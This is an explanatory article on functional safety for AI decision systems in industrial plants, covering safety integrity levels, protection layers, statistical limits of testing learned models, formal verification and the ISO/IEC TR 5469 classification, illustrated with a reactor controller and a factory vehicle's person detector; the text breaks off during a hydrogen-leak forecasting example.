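# Functional safety for AI decision systems in industry: fault tolerance, graceful degradation and safe adaptation

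## What does functional safety promise?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. Its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the process, machinery and nuclear industries have their own standards that build on it. In an introductory guide, IEC (2004) uses an electric motor to show what the term covers. A thermal sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

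Functional safety promises less than its name might suggest. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so some risk always remains and engineers have to say how much. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, puts designing the hazard out first, adding guards and protective devices second, and informing the user last. Functional safety belongs to the second step, so it isn't needed where design has already removed the hazard. For example, a plant that holds too little reactant to burst its vessel needs no device to prevent the burst.

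AI systems in this field have varying degrees of control over equipment. An AI decision system contains a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by an engineer. The model's output selects an action on industrial equipment or helps a person select one. Some of these systems only advise, for instance by flagging a worn bearing to the maintenance crew. Others propose a set point that an operator can accept or refuse. In direct control, the model's output moves the valve or steers the vehicle without a person approving the action. ISO/IEC list manufacturing robots, machine health monitoring and automated vehicles among the successful applications of machine learning.

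The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote its guidance on control systems while parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, and it treated direct process control by an expert system or a learning system as novel. The IEC also counts decision-support tools as safety-related systems wherever a wrong result affects safety, even though these tools only give advice.

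### A reactor and a vehicle

In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, an AI controller might read temperatures, pressures and flows, and set the coolant flow to keep the yield high. A separate high-temperature trip has its own sensor, simple logic and valves. When the temperature reaches a fixed limit, the trip shuts off the feed and opens an emergency coolant supply.

The second example is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a factory where people also walk. A learned model picks out people in the camera images, and the vehicle slows or stops when somebody is in the way.

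IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the heat of the reaction or the moving mass of the vehicle. The hazardous event in these examples is the runaway reaction or the collision, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. One example is shutting the feed and opening the emergency coolant at the limit. Another is the vehicle braking for a person. This is a protective stop, one of two example safety functions that *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents.

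The vehicle's safe state is usually standstill, but switching everything off in the reactor would leave a hot reaction with no coolant. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones that need continued effort, such as injecting an inhibitor or supplying emergency cooling. An active safe state depends on electricity, water and stirring, each of which can fail in ways that are hard to see. In HSE's example, an agitator has lost its blades. The shaft still turns at the right speed, but heat transfer drops and the reaction starts to run away, so the plant should measure the torque.

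The two AI systems also differ in whether they are part of the safety function. The reactor's AI is outside it and serves production, like the ordinary control systems that HSE's *Functional safety* describes. Designers build those systems for flexible operation and high output, but accidents often result from their failure. The trip exists to catch such failures. The vehicle's AI is inside the safety function if nothing else makes the vehicle stop for a person. The same model with the same error rate would therefore pose quite different engineering problems in the two positions.

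### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the resulting wrong internal state, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years. Suppose the vehicle's training images showed almost nobody crouching. That gap is a fault, but it has no effect while everyone in the aisle stands upright. When a fitter kneels to pick up a bolt, the model labels the shape as a box (the error) and the vehicle does not brake (the failure). Many errors never lead to a failure, for example when the model labels the next camera frame correctly and the vehicle still has room to stop.

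Egawa and Mariani define an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. This definition works well for the person detector, since a person is either in the aisle or not. It works less well for the reactor, where nobody has written down the correct coolant flow for every moment and an engineer may recognise the error only from the rising temperature.

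Failures also differ in their causes. A random hardware failure results from wear or physical disturbance, such as when a contact corrodes or a valve sticks. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but records of many valves give a failure rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the specification, design, data or procedures, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. Replacing a stuck valve fixes the problem, but a new computer running the same model will still fail to detect the kneeling fitter, as will every other vehicle in the fleet.

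According to ISO/IEC, random failures were the main concern when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and attention moved to systematic failures as software took over more of these functions. Learned models continue this shift, since most of their mistakes are not caused by wear.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function needs two specifications, one for what it must do and one for how likely it must be to do it. The IEC illustrates this with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The first specification is that lifting the cover by 5 mm or more must cut the motor's power and apply the brake, so that the blade stops within one second. The second is a safety integrity level (SIL), here SIL 2, which applies to everything in the loop, from the switch on the cover to the brake.

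The first specification for the vehicle is hard to write. "Stop when a person is in the path" has no figure like the 5 mm, because nobody can list every posture, garment and kind of light beforehand. ISO/IEC note more generally that developers of AI functions work less from a specification and more from data.

The second specification has four levels, which can be measured in two ways. HSE sets the boundary between the two measures at one demand a year. The reactor trip should be needed less often than that, so its measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the temperature reaches the limit. The vehicle meets people many times in a shift, so its measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

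| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The figures for functions on demand match those in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a tutorial from a cross-industry group. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a safety equipment maker's summary of the machinery standard, has the same hourly bands for SIL 1 to 3. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand.

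Small hourly failure rates add up over a fleet. At the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, a vehicle has one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years of continuous running. A hundred such vehicles would together have one about every 14 months. Not every dangerous failure hurts somebody, since a person also has to be in the way.

For the trip, the difficulty is that it spends nearly all its life doing nothing, so a fault can sit there unseen. HSE explain that the chance of a hidden dangerous fault grows with time until somebody finds the fault and repairs it. If such faults arise at a constant rate λ, the chance that one is present after a time t is roughly λt. Averaged over the interval T between two proof tests (tests meant to uncover exactly these faults), it comes to

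average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2.

The 61508 Association gives the example of a shutoff valve assembly with 2.1 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. With one test a year (every 8,760 hours), the formula gives a single assembly an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0092, barely inside SIL 2. Testing twice a year would halve that probability.

The tutorial then calculates the probability of failure for a complete function that protects a process against high pressure. The function has three pressure transmitters, two of which must agree, duplicated or triplicated logic modules, and two valve assemblies, either of which is enough. The transmitters contribute 0.000236, the logic 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105. The total of 0.00129 gives a risk reduction factor of 777, which is within SIL 2. Roughly four fifths of the total comes from the valves and almost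 none from the logic. The factor drops to 295 once the calculation allows for proof tests that miss some faults and for a larger share of common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several channels together.

This arithmetic covers only random hardware failures. The result would still be 777 if an engineer had set the trip to the wrong pressure. IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures mainly through rigorous specification, development and checking, with stricter requirements at higher levels. For an AI system, the calculation includes the failure rate of the processor that runs the model but not the model's own mistakes.

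### Multiplying layers

Few plants rely on a single device for safety. Suppose the reactor would run away once in 10 years without any protection, and the company wants no more than one runaway in 10,000 years. The protection must then make runaways at least 1,000 times less frequent.

The starting figure is realistic. HSE do not accept a claim of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years, for an ordinary control system. They also count that system's failure as part of what starts the accident and give the system no credit as protection. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, applies the same limit even where a plant's own records show fewer failures, unless the control system as a whole meets the process industry's functional safety standard. A few years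 of good performance therefore do not exempt an AI controller from the limit.

The target is also not especially strict. For a single accident scenario with one death, the Buncefield guidance treats a frequency between once in 10,000 years and once in 100,000 years as tolerable only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Below that range, it counts the risk as broadly acceptable. The threshold is lower when more deaths are possible.

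Now add two layers. The first is an alarm to which an operator responds by stopping the feed. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to act correctly is 0.1, or 0.01 at best where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training. The second is the trip, with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. A runaway now requires the AI controller, the operator and the trip all to fail:

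0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

That is one runaway in 10,000 years, exactly on target. The first term matters as much as the other two. If the AI controller sent the temperature towards the limit once a year instead of once every ten years, the same layers would allow a runaway every 1,000 years.

The multiplication holds only for independent protection layers. Under the Buncefield guidance, a measure counts as a layer only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. An effective measure can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, all by itself, so an alarm that nobody has time to answer does not count.

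Independence is the condition that plants most easily lose without noticing. If the alarm uses the same temperature sensor as the AI controller and that sensor drifts low, the false reading makes the controller cut the coolant and also keeps the alarm silent. The calculation then can't credit the alarm in this scenario, and the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, ten times the tolerable frequency.

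The loss can occur even without a shared part. In general, the last factor should be the probability that the trip fails *given that* the alarm layer has already failed. If one cause, such as a botched calibration round, can make both layers fail, this conditional probability might be 0.1 even though the trip fails only once in a hundred demands overall. The product is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, again 0.001 per year. Test records for the separate layers would not reveal the problem, because neither layer has become less reliable on its own.

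### Carrying on, stopping, or doing less

Equipment can respond to a failed part in three ways. One is fault tolerance, which means the function continues. Avižienis and colleagues define it as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. In a simple example from the tutorial, one of three pressure transmitters can fail and the other two still produce a correct vote.

Fail-safe behaviour gives up the function and brings the equipment to its safe state. In the classic device, power holds a valve open against a spring, which closes it if the wire is cut or the air supply is lost. This is cheap and dependable where stopping is harmless, but it interrupts production each time a harmless fault causes a spurious trip. For the reactor's coolant valve, the spring should open the valve instead.

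Graceful degradation lies in between and keeps part of the function. A vehicle that has lost one of its cameras might continue at walking pace, slow enough to stop within the range its remaining cameras cover. A reactor that has lost its AI controller might run on a simple controller, with less feed and a lower yield. Engineers call this kind of planned, reduced operation a degraded mode.

*Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (Bychkov, 2026) sets a minimum quality for each function of an edge system, in which computers are placed close to the equipment they serve. In the strong form of stability, no disturbance from a stated set pushes a function below its minimum. In the weak form, quality may fall below the minimum, even to zero, provided it recovers within a finite time. The weak form is enough for a logging service. But a vehicle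 moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres during the two seconds its person detector takes to restart, so it must brake as soon as the detector stops working unless another system is monitoring the path.

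## How do AI systems fail, and can testing show that failures are rare?

A learned model such as the vehicle's person detector can deliver a label for every camera frame, on time and in the right format, and still get one wrong. This failure is harder to notice than a detector that drops out for two seconds. Safety engineers normally look for such mistakes by comparing a program with its specification and testing it at its limits, but both methods work less well for a learned model.

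### What goes wrong in a learned model

A reviewer can check the trip's logic against its written temperature limit, but the person detector's only specification is its labelled training images. If none of them shows a person crouching, a reviewer will find no error in any document. Engineers can still specify part of the requirement. In an experiment in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025), a detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. This specifies distance, confidence and time, but engineers still have to rely on the images to define what a pedestrian is.

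The experiment tested YOLOv4, an object-detection network, in 100 ordinary and 100 hard scenes in a driving simulator. The hard scenes had rain, fog, low sun, or street furniture in front of people. The network was 99% reliable in the ordinary scenes. It failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the hard scenes, without any internal sign of trouble. In one scene, it lost a pedestrian in the glare for 12 consecutive frames. In another, a mailbox covered up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the network's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before it recovered. That dip also counted as a failure, so not all 31 failures were missed pedestrians. In two scenes, the network labeled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence. These two failures would be the most worrying in a factory, because a confident wrong label would not make a vehicle slow down unless something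 else checked the detector while it ran.

Conditions also drift away from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose the reactor's AI controller learned from a year in which the cooling jacket was clean. As deposits build up, the same coolant flow removes less heat, and what the model learned gradually becomes wrong. Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, recommend that developers specify the operating envelope, for instance as a permitted range for each sensor, so that operators can tell early when data fall outside it. Their example is a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated industrial fermentation. Separate ranges are easy to write down, but they miss unusual combinations. For example, a fouled jacket can give a coolant flow and a temperature that are each normal but never occurred together in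 training.

A model's failure rate changes with the mix of situations, even if the model stays the same. If 1% of a vehicle's scenes were as hard as the simulated ones, YOLOv4 would fail to meet the requirement in about 1.3% of all scenes. If 20% were, it would fail in about 7%.

Sensor faults cause a related problem. A temperature sensor in the reactor may drift low, pick up noise or stick at its last reading. A stuck reading looks like an unusually steady process, and the controller responds as if it were one.

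Finally, a small change in the input can change the output. For the vehicle, that change might be a reflective strip on a jacket. *Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this sensitivity as well known in deep networks, though the tiny changes that researchers compute to fool a network rarely occur unless an attacker introduces them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such behaviour undermines ordinary engineering judgement. A mechanical engineer can test a beam at ten tonnes and conclude that it will also carry nine, but digital systems have no such continuity. A detector that labels two images correctly may still mislabel an image halfway between them.

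### Measurements on industrial data

*Quantifying Robustness* measured how bad sensors affect forecasting models, which industry uses to predict how equipment will behave. The team trained more than 10,000 models of nine types on six datasets, including one from a scaled-down water treatment plant. Each model used 90 time steps to predict the next 30. The team then added faults such as drift, noise and missing data to 10% of the sensors, at increasing severity. For each fault, they divided the model's normal error by its error under the fault and averaged the result over severities. They then multiplied the averages for all faults to get a score, where 1 means that the faults did no harm.

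DLinear, a simple linear model, was the most accurate type but had the lowest score, 0.28. The LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a series step by step, had the highest score, 0.64, although its error on clean data was about twice DLinear's. Scores varied widely between datasets, so the exact ranking is not very informative. The score is also based on ratios, which favors inaccurate models because they have less accuracy to lose.

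A follow-up, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, deals with that objection by reporting the actual error under faults as well. It tests seven forecasters on four datasets with eight faults. The sensor faults grow in severity and can affect up to half of the continuous channels. These are some of the results, with each model's error (mean squared error, so lower is better) under its own worst fault:

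| Data | Model | Error, clean data | Error, worst fault | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine power | ModernTCN | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18-fold |
| Wind turbine power | GRU | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06-fold |
| Road traffic | PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68-fold |
| Road traffic | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27-fold |
| Road traffic | Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91-fold |

On both datasets, the most accurate model on clean data was not the best one when a sensor was faulty. The gap was small for the turbine and for the two leading traffic models. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model that forecasts without training on the plant's own data, did much worse under faults. Training on deliberately awkward inputs made models less sensitive to faults on the turbine and air-quality data but more sensitive on the traffic data.

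The benchmark injects one fault at a time and leaves out feedback. Feedback matters for the reactor because the controller's response to a false reading changes the temperature itself. Windmann and colleagues say their scores cannot certify safety and recommend testing against faults recorded at the actual plant.

For robots, the most comprehensive assessment covers documentation more than behaviour. A robot foundation model is a large model, pretrained on data from many tasks, that an engineer can adapt to new jobs or robots with little extra work. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 industrial criteria. The best, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18. Only 3.4% of the papers met at least one criterion on safety and compliance, and 4.9% met one on real-time performance, while about three quarters met one on adaptability.

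A language model, GPT-5.1, made all 48,276 judgements by reading the papers. On three papers that an expert also rated, it wrongly credited 1.9% of the unmet criteria and overlooked 22.6% of the met ones, so the totals are probably somewhat low. The survey included no observation of robots at work, and some criteria concern logging or documentation that a research paper would not normally mention. It therefore does not measure how often these robots would hurt a person, but it does show that a company wanting to argue for their safety would find very little published evidence to start from.

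### How many tests without a failure?

The obvious way to get such evidence is to test the system many times. Suppose a safety function fails with probability p on each demand and the demands are independent. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record would be a surprise for a function that bad. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for n gives

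n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 3/p demands without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. For a function in continuous use with λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ.

For the upper limit of each safety integrity level, this means:

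| Level | Demands without failure | Hours without failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

The reactor trip falls under the column for demands, and the vehicle under the column for hours. A single vehicle could not practically complete the 3 million hours needed to demonstrate even SIL 2, but a hundred identical vehicles running continuously could complete them in about three and a half years.

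These figures are minimums because they assume no failures. A function with a true failure probability of 0.005 is well within SIL 2, but it would complete 300 demands without a failure only 22% of the time. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 470 demands in total to support the same claim.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument for aircraft. If a computer is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with a single test computer and 114 years with 10,000. They call systems with fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour ultra-reliable, which is the same threshold at which SIL 3 begins.

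Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 16 days. A learned model replacing the reactor trip might come close to this, since a computer can replay thousands of temperature histories in an hour. But someone still has to know the right response to each history, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

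Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion and then sees t₀ failure-free hours should expect the next t hours to be failure-free with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 95% sure of one failure-free year, the observer would first need to see 19 failure-free years.

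Repairing faults during testing doesn't close the gap, because the easiest faults to find appear first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair record of one experimental program and found that it would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but that the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

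*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* shows that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but elsewhere recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### What the numbers assume

The most fragile assumption is that test conditions match use. Suppose the vehicle's detector misses half of all kneeling people but nobody else, and one encounter in 1,000 involves a kneeling person. Its failure probability is 0.0005 per encounter, and it will pass a test of 300 encounters 86% of the time, usually without meeting a kneeling person. During a maintenance week, one encounter in 50 might involve a kneeling fitter. The failure probability then rises twentyfold to 0.01, although the test report is unchanged. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

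A failure-free record applies only to the model version that produced it, because retraining can change the response to every input, including those the old version handled well. Operating hours can be pooled across a fleet only if every vehicle runs the same version in comparable conditions.

It is easy to overestimate how many independent tests a data set contains. A camera that takes ten frames a second records the same kneeling fitter fifty times in five seconds, but those frames amount to far fewer than fifty independent tests. Counting each encounter as one test is safer, though successive encounters in the same badly lit aisle still resemble each other.

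Someone also has to judge correctly whether each response was right, which is difficult, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a vehicle brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. An analyst has to work out what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked, and the answer depends on a model.

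### Starting from more than the test record

The pessimistic results above assume that the test record is the only evidence. Engineers usually know more, such as how well similar products have worked. Bayesian inference combines such prior knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely every possible failure probability is. Few people could honestly give one. Some choose a uniform distribution to look neutral, but *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks (2020)* warns that this adds unjustified assumptions and can be dangerously optimistic.

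Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of prior belief. In a robot example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments (2018)*, an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many prior distributions agree with that statement. The method finds the one that gives the worst answer after the test results are taken into account, and reports that answer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out where the worst distribution lies.

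With the same 90% belief, 300 demands without a failure reduce the worst-case probability that a safety function fails on the next demand from about 0.1 to at most 0.0011. Before the tests, the worst distribution puts the remaining 10% on certain failure. The tests rule that out. The worst distribution that is still plausible puts 90% on a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and 10% on about 0.0045, which raises the estimate even though a function that unreliable has a fair chance of surviving 300 demands. An observer with a uniform prior would need roughly 900 demands without a failure to reach the same figure.

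More testing hardly improves on this. The assessor did not say how far below 0.001 the true value lies, so the worst case can never fall below 0.001.

The result therefore depends almost entirely on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered one possible source, the track record of a development method. If n earlier products all met their target, an observer without other knowledge should give the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it too. Ten successes in a row give 92%, which would be enough here. But the company would have to know that each of the ten met the target and that the new product resembles them. Establishing the first takes about 3,000 failure-free demands per product. The resemblance is hard to defend for a model trained on a new factory's images.

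The calculation can also go wrong when the data lack detail. A vehicle's log might record that the detector failed, but not whether the vehicle stopped unnecessarily or the detector missed a person. In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The 2025 paper cites earlier results in which small departures from the assumption that demands are independent had a large effect on the conclusion.

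The method can be applied in stages, so a company does not have to claim full confidence in its vehicles' safety at the start. In a scheme by Bishop and colleagues, which Salako and Muhammad review, the company first deploys a small fleet, which limits the harm that a hidden fault could do. Safe operation at each stage supports the confidence needed for the next. However, building this record exposes pedestrians to vehicles whose reliability is still uncertain.

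Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions the need for such high reliability. A plant with an independent trip can accept an AI controller that causes a demand on it once a year, provided the other protection layers are strong enough. Three years without a failure would support a claim of one demand a year.

### Simulation and scenario coverage

A simulator can produce in a night what a factory produces in years, and it can produce the rare cases on purpose. Importance sampling keeps the statistics honest when a tester does this. Suppose the tester simulates 300 encounters and makes half the people kneel instead of one in 1,000. The detector misses 75 of the 150 kneeling people. Kneeling is now 500 times as common as in the factory, so each of these misses counts for only 1/500:

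75 × (1/500) / 300 = 0.0005.

This estimate matches the true failure probability given earlier, and it took only 300 encounters. Ordinary testing with that many encounters would usually have found no failures. The tester can also reweight the same results for the maintenance week, which gives the correct value of 0.01.

The saving applies only to the cases that the tester thought of. The other 150 people were standing, and finding no failures among them supports an upper bound of only 2% on the failure rate, so the common case still needs thousands of runs. Calculating the weights requires a good estimate of how often people kneel. A simulated fitter must also look like a real one to the network, which nobody can establish inside the simulator. Zhao and colleagues, whom Salako and Muhammad cite, want scenario testing to have firmer statistical grounds for deciding when to stop and for judging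 how much risk remains and how faithful the simulation is.

Testing can instead aim for scenario coverage, where the tester lists the conditions that matter, such as posture, clothing, lighting and distance, and checks that the tests include every combination. This finds gaps that random testing would miss, and would probably have found the kneeling fitter. Coverage alone doesn't give a failure probability. Six postures, six kinds of clothing, five kinds of light and six distances make 1,080 combinations. Running each once shows that the detector can handle it, but bounding the failure probability of every combination below 1% would take 300 runs of each, or 324,000 in total. Coverage can also look complete when the list omits a condition, such as wet floors that mirror people's legs.

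### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification tools try to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, rather than testing only a sample. The range can include infinitely many inputs.

A very small network shows how this works. Let x be the reactor's temperature above its set point, in tens of degrees, and let the network calculate the extra coolant flow as

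y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2).

The engineer wants proof that y is never negative for x between 0 and 3, so that the network never cuts coolant when the reactor is too hot. The tool first bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y is never negative, because it combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, which never occur together. The tool then splits the range at x = 2. Below 2, the second term is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. Above 2, the first term is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is again at least 0, which completes the proof.

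Larger networks need more splits, and each split can double the number of cases, so thirty successive splits could produce a billion. The largest network that can be verified depends on the input range and the property, because a narrow range or a simple property needs fewer splits. In 2025, Yang and Wang judged that verification gives strong guarantees where it is tractable, but is limited by the size of production networks and the range of properties it can express. They treated YOLOv4 as a black box and did not try to verify it. In the same year, the *Industrial AI Robustness Card* described worst-case guarantees as not broadly applicable to typical industrial uses. A compact controller with a few sensor inputs is therefore a much better candidate for verification than a camera-based detector.

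The kind of property matters as much as the size. For the reactor, an engineer can write the requirement as an inequality between temperature and coolant flow. For camera images, the usual property is local robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to a particular image alters its label. A proof of this rules out the sudden switches described earlier, but only around that image. It doesn't show that the label is correct, so the proof could also hold for an image of a kneeling fitter that the network labels as a box.

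Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that any proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description can be wrong. The toy controller above provably never cuts coolant when x is between 0 and 3. But if the temperature sensor sticks at a reading below the set point, x stays negative, outside the range the proof covers, while the reactor heats up.

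## Where in a plant should an AI system be allowed to decide?

Neither tests nor proofs can yet show that a large learned model fails rarely enough to perform a demanding safety function, so safety depends heavily on where a plant uses it. In TR 5469, their 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO and IEC classify AI systems by where they are used. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

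### Usage levels and technology classes

The scheme has two axes. The first is the usage level, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can decide automatically | The vehicle's person detector triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, cannot decide automatically | A model reports that a safety camera is getting dirty |
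| B1 | Development only, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool derives the trip's logic from plant data |
| B2 | Development only, no automatic decision | A tool suggests hazards for an engineer to review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The reactor's AI controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to segregation and control of its behaviour | A walled-off model grades samples of the product |

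The reactor's AI controller belongs at level C rather than level D, even though the trip has its own sensor, logic and valves. The example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and a controller that lets the temperature drift towards the limit raises that rate.

The second axis is the technology class, which describes how far existing safety methods apply. Developers can build and review a class I system entirely under existing functional safety standards. Those standards cover only part of a class II system, but developers can find additional methods for the rest. In class III, developers can't find methods to fill the gap. One product may contain several classes. The software libraries that run the vehicle's network can go through an ordinary review and belong to class I, while the network itself would be class II or III. For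 the reactor, a linear coolant formula with coefficients chosen by an engineer would be class I, and a small network with a proof of its output limits could plausibly be class II.

For class I, existing methods work at every usage level. Class II needs an extra set of requirements. In 2024, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods for class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class. The model may keep learning during operation only at level D.

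A company with a large, opaque network has a strong incentive to claim level D rather than level C. It has no recognised route at level C, but at level D it hardly has to argue about the network at all.

The scheme is only an example in a technical report, so nobody has to follow it. HSE's older approach is less strict about the reactor's controller, because the trip only has to be good enough for the failure rate that designers assume the controller has. But a new AI controller has no record to support the lowest rate that HSE lets designers assume for an ordinary control system, so a cautious designer would assume a higher one.

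Level B gets less attention, perhaps because the AI is no longer in use when the plant starts up. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance for safety engineers, mentions vendors who promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80%. It warns that an engineer who starts from an AI-generated hazard list may stop looking for hazards missing from it. The paper cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The size of the effect may differ for safety engineers. But a hazard that nobody lists gets no safety function, however well the trips for other hazards are built.

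### Three ways to surround a model

TR 5469 favours a robust architecture over improving the AI alone, and it describes three patterns that designers can use separately or together. In the first, a detection mechanism switches to a non-AI backup, such as a conventional controller or a power cut, when it finds a problem. In the second, a supervisor keeps the AI's actions within limits that engineers consider safe. The third uses a voter to combine the outputs of redundant models.

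Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety architecture that the research institute built for the technology company Hitachi. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered the shared workspace in various ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error, which gives no guarantee about the planner's output. The team surrounded the planner with protective, monitoring and checking measures and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios.

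Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. The safeguards also reduced availability, because they sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but its project summary gives no figures for either effect. The simulated person is another limitation, since real workers may behave in ways the simulation did not include.

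### A leak forecast beside an emergency shutdown

Ships that run on compressed hydrogen take it on board from the shore, an operation called bunkering. If a pipe connection leaks inside the ship, hydrogen collects in a confined space and can burn once it makes up 4% of the air. At that point an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Operators want to avoid reaching that point, because a shutdown is expensive and is the last barrier before a possible explosion.

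In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) propose a two-model AI system that would give earlier warning. The first model, a group of seven small neural networks, starts when any of 29 sensors reads more than 0.9% hydrogen. It estimates the size of the leak from the next ten seconds of readings and holds that estimate fixed. The second, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a range with each prediction), uses the estimate to forecast how the hydrogen concentration will develop throughout the space. The forecast takes seconds, while a conventional simulation of the gas flow would take hours.

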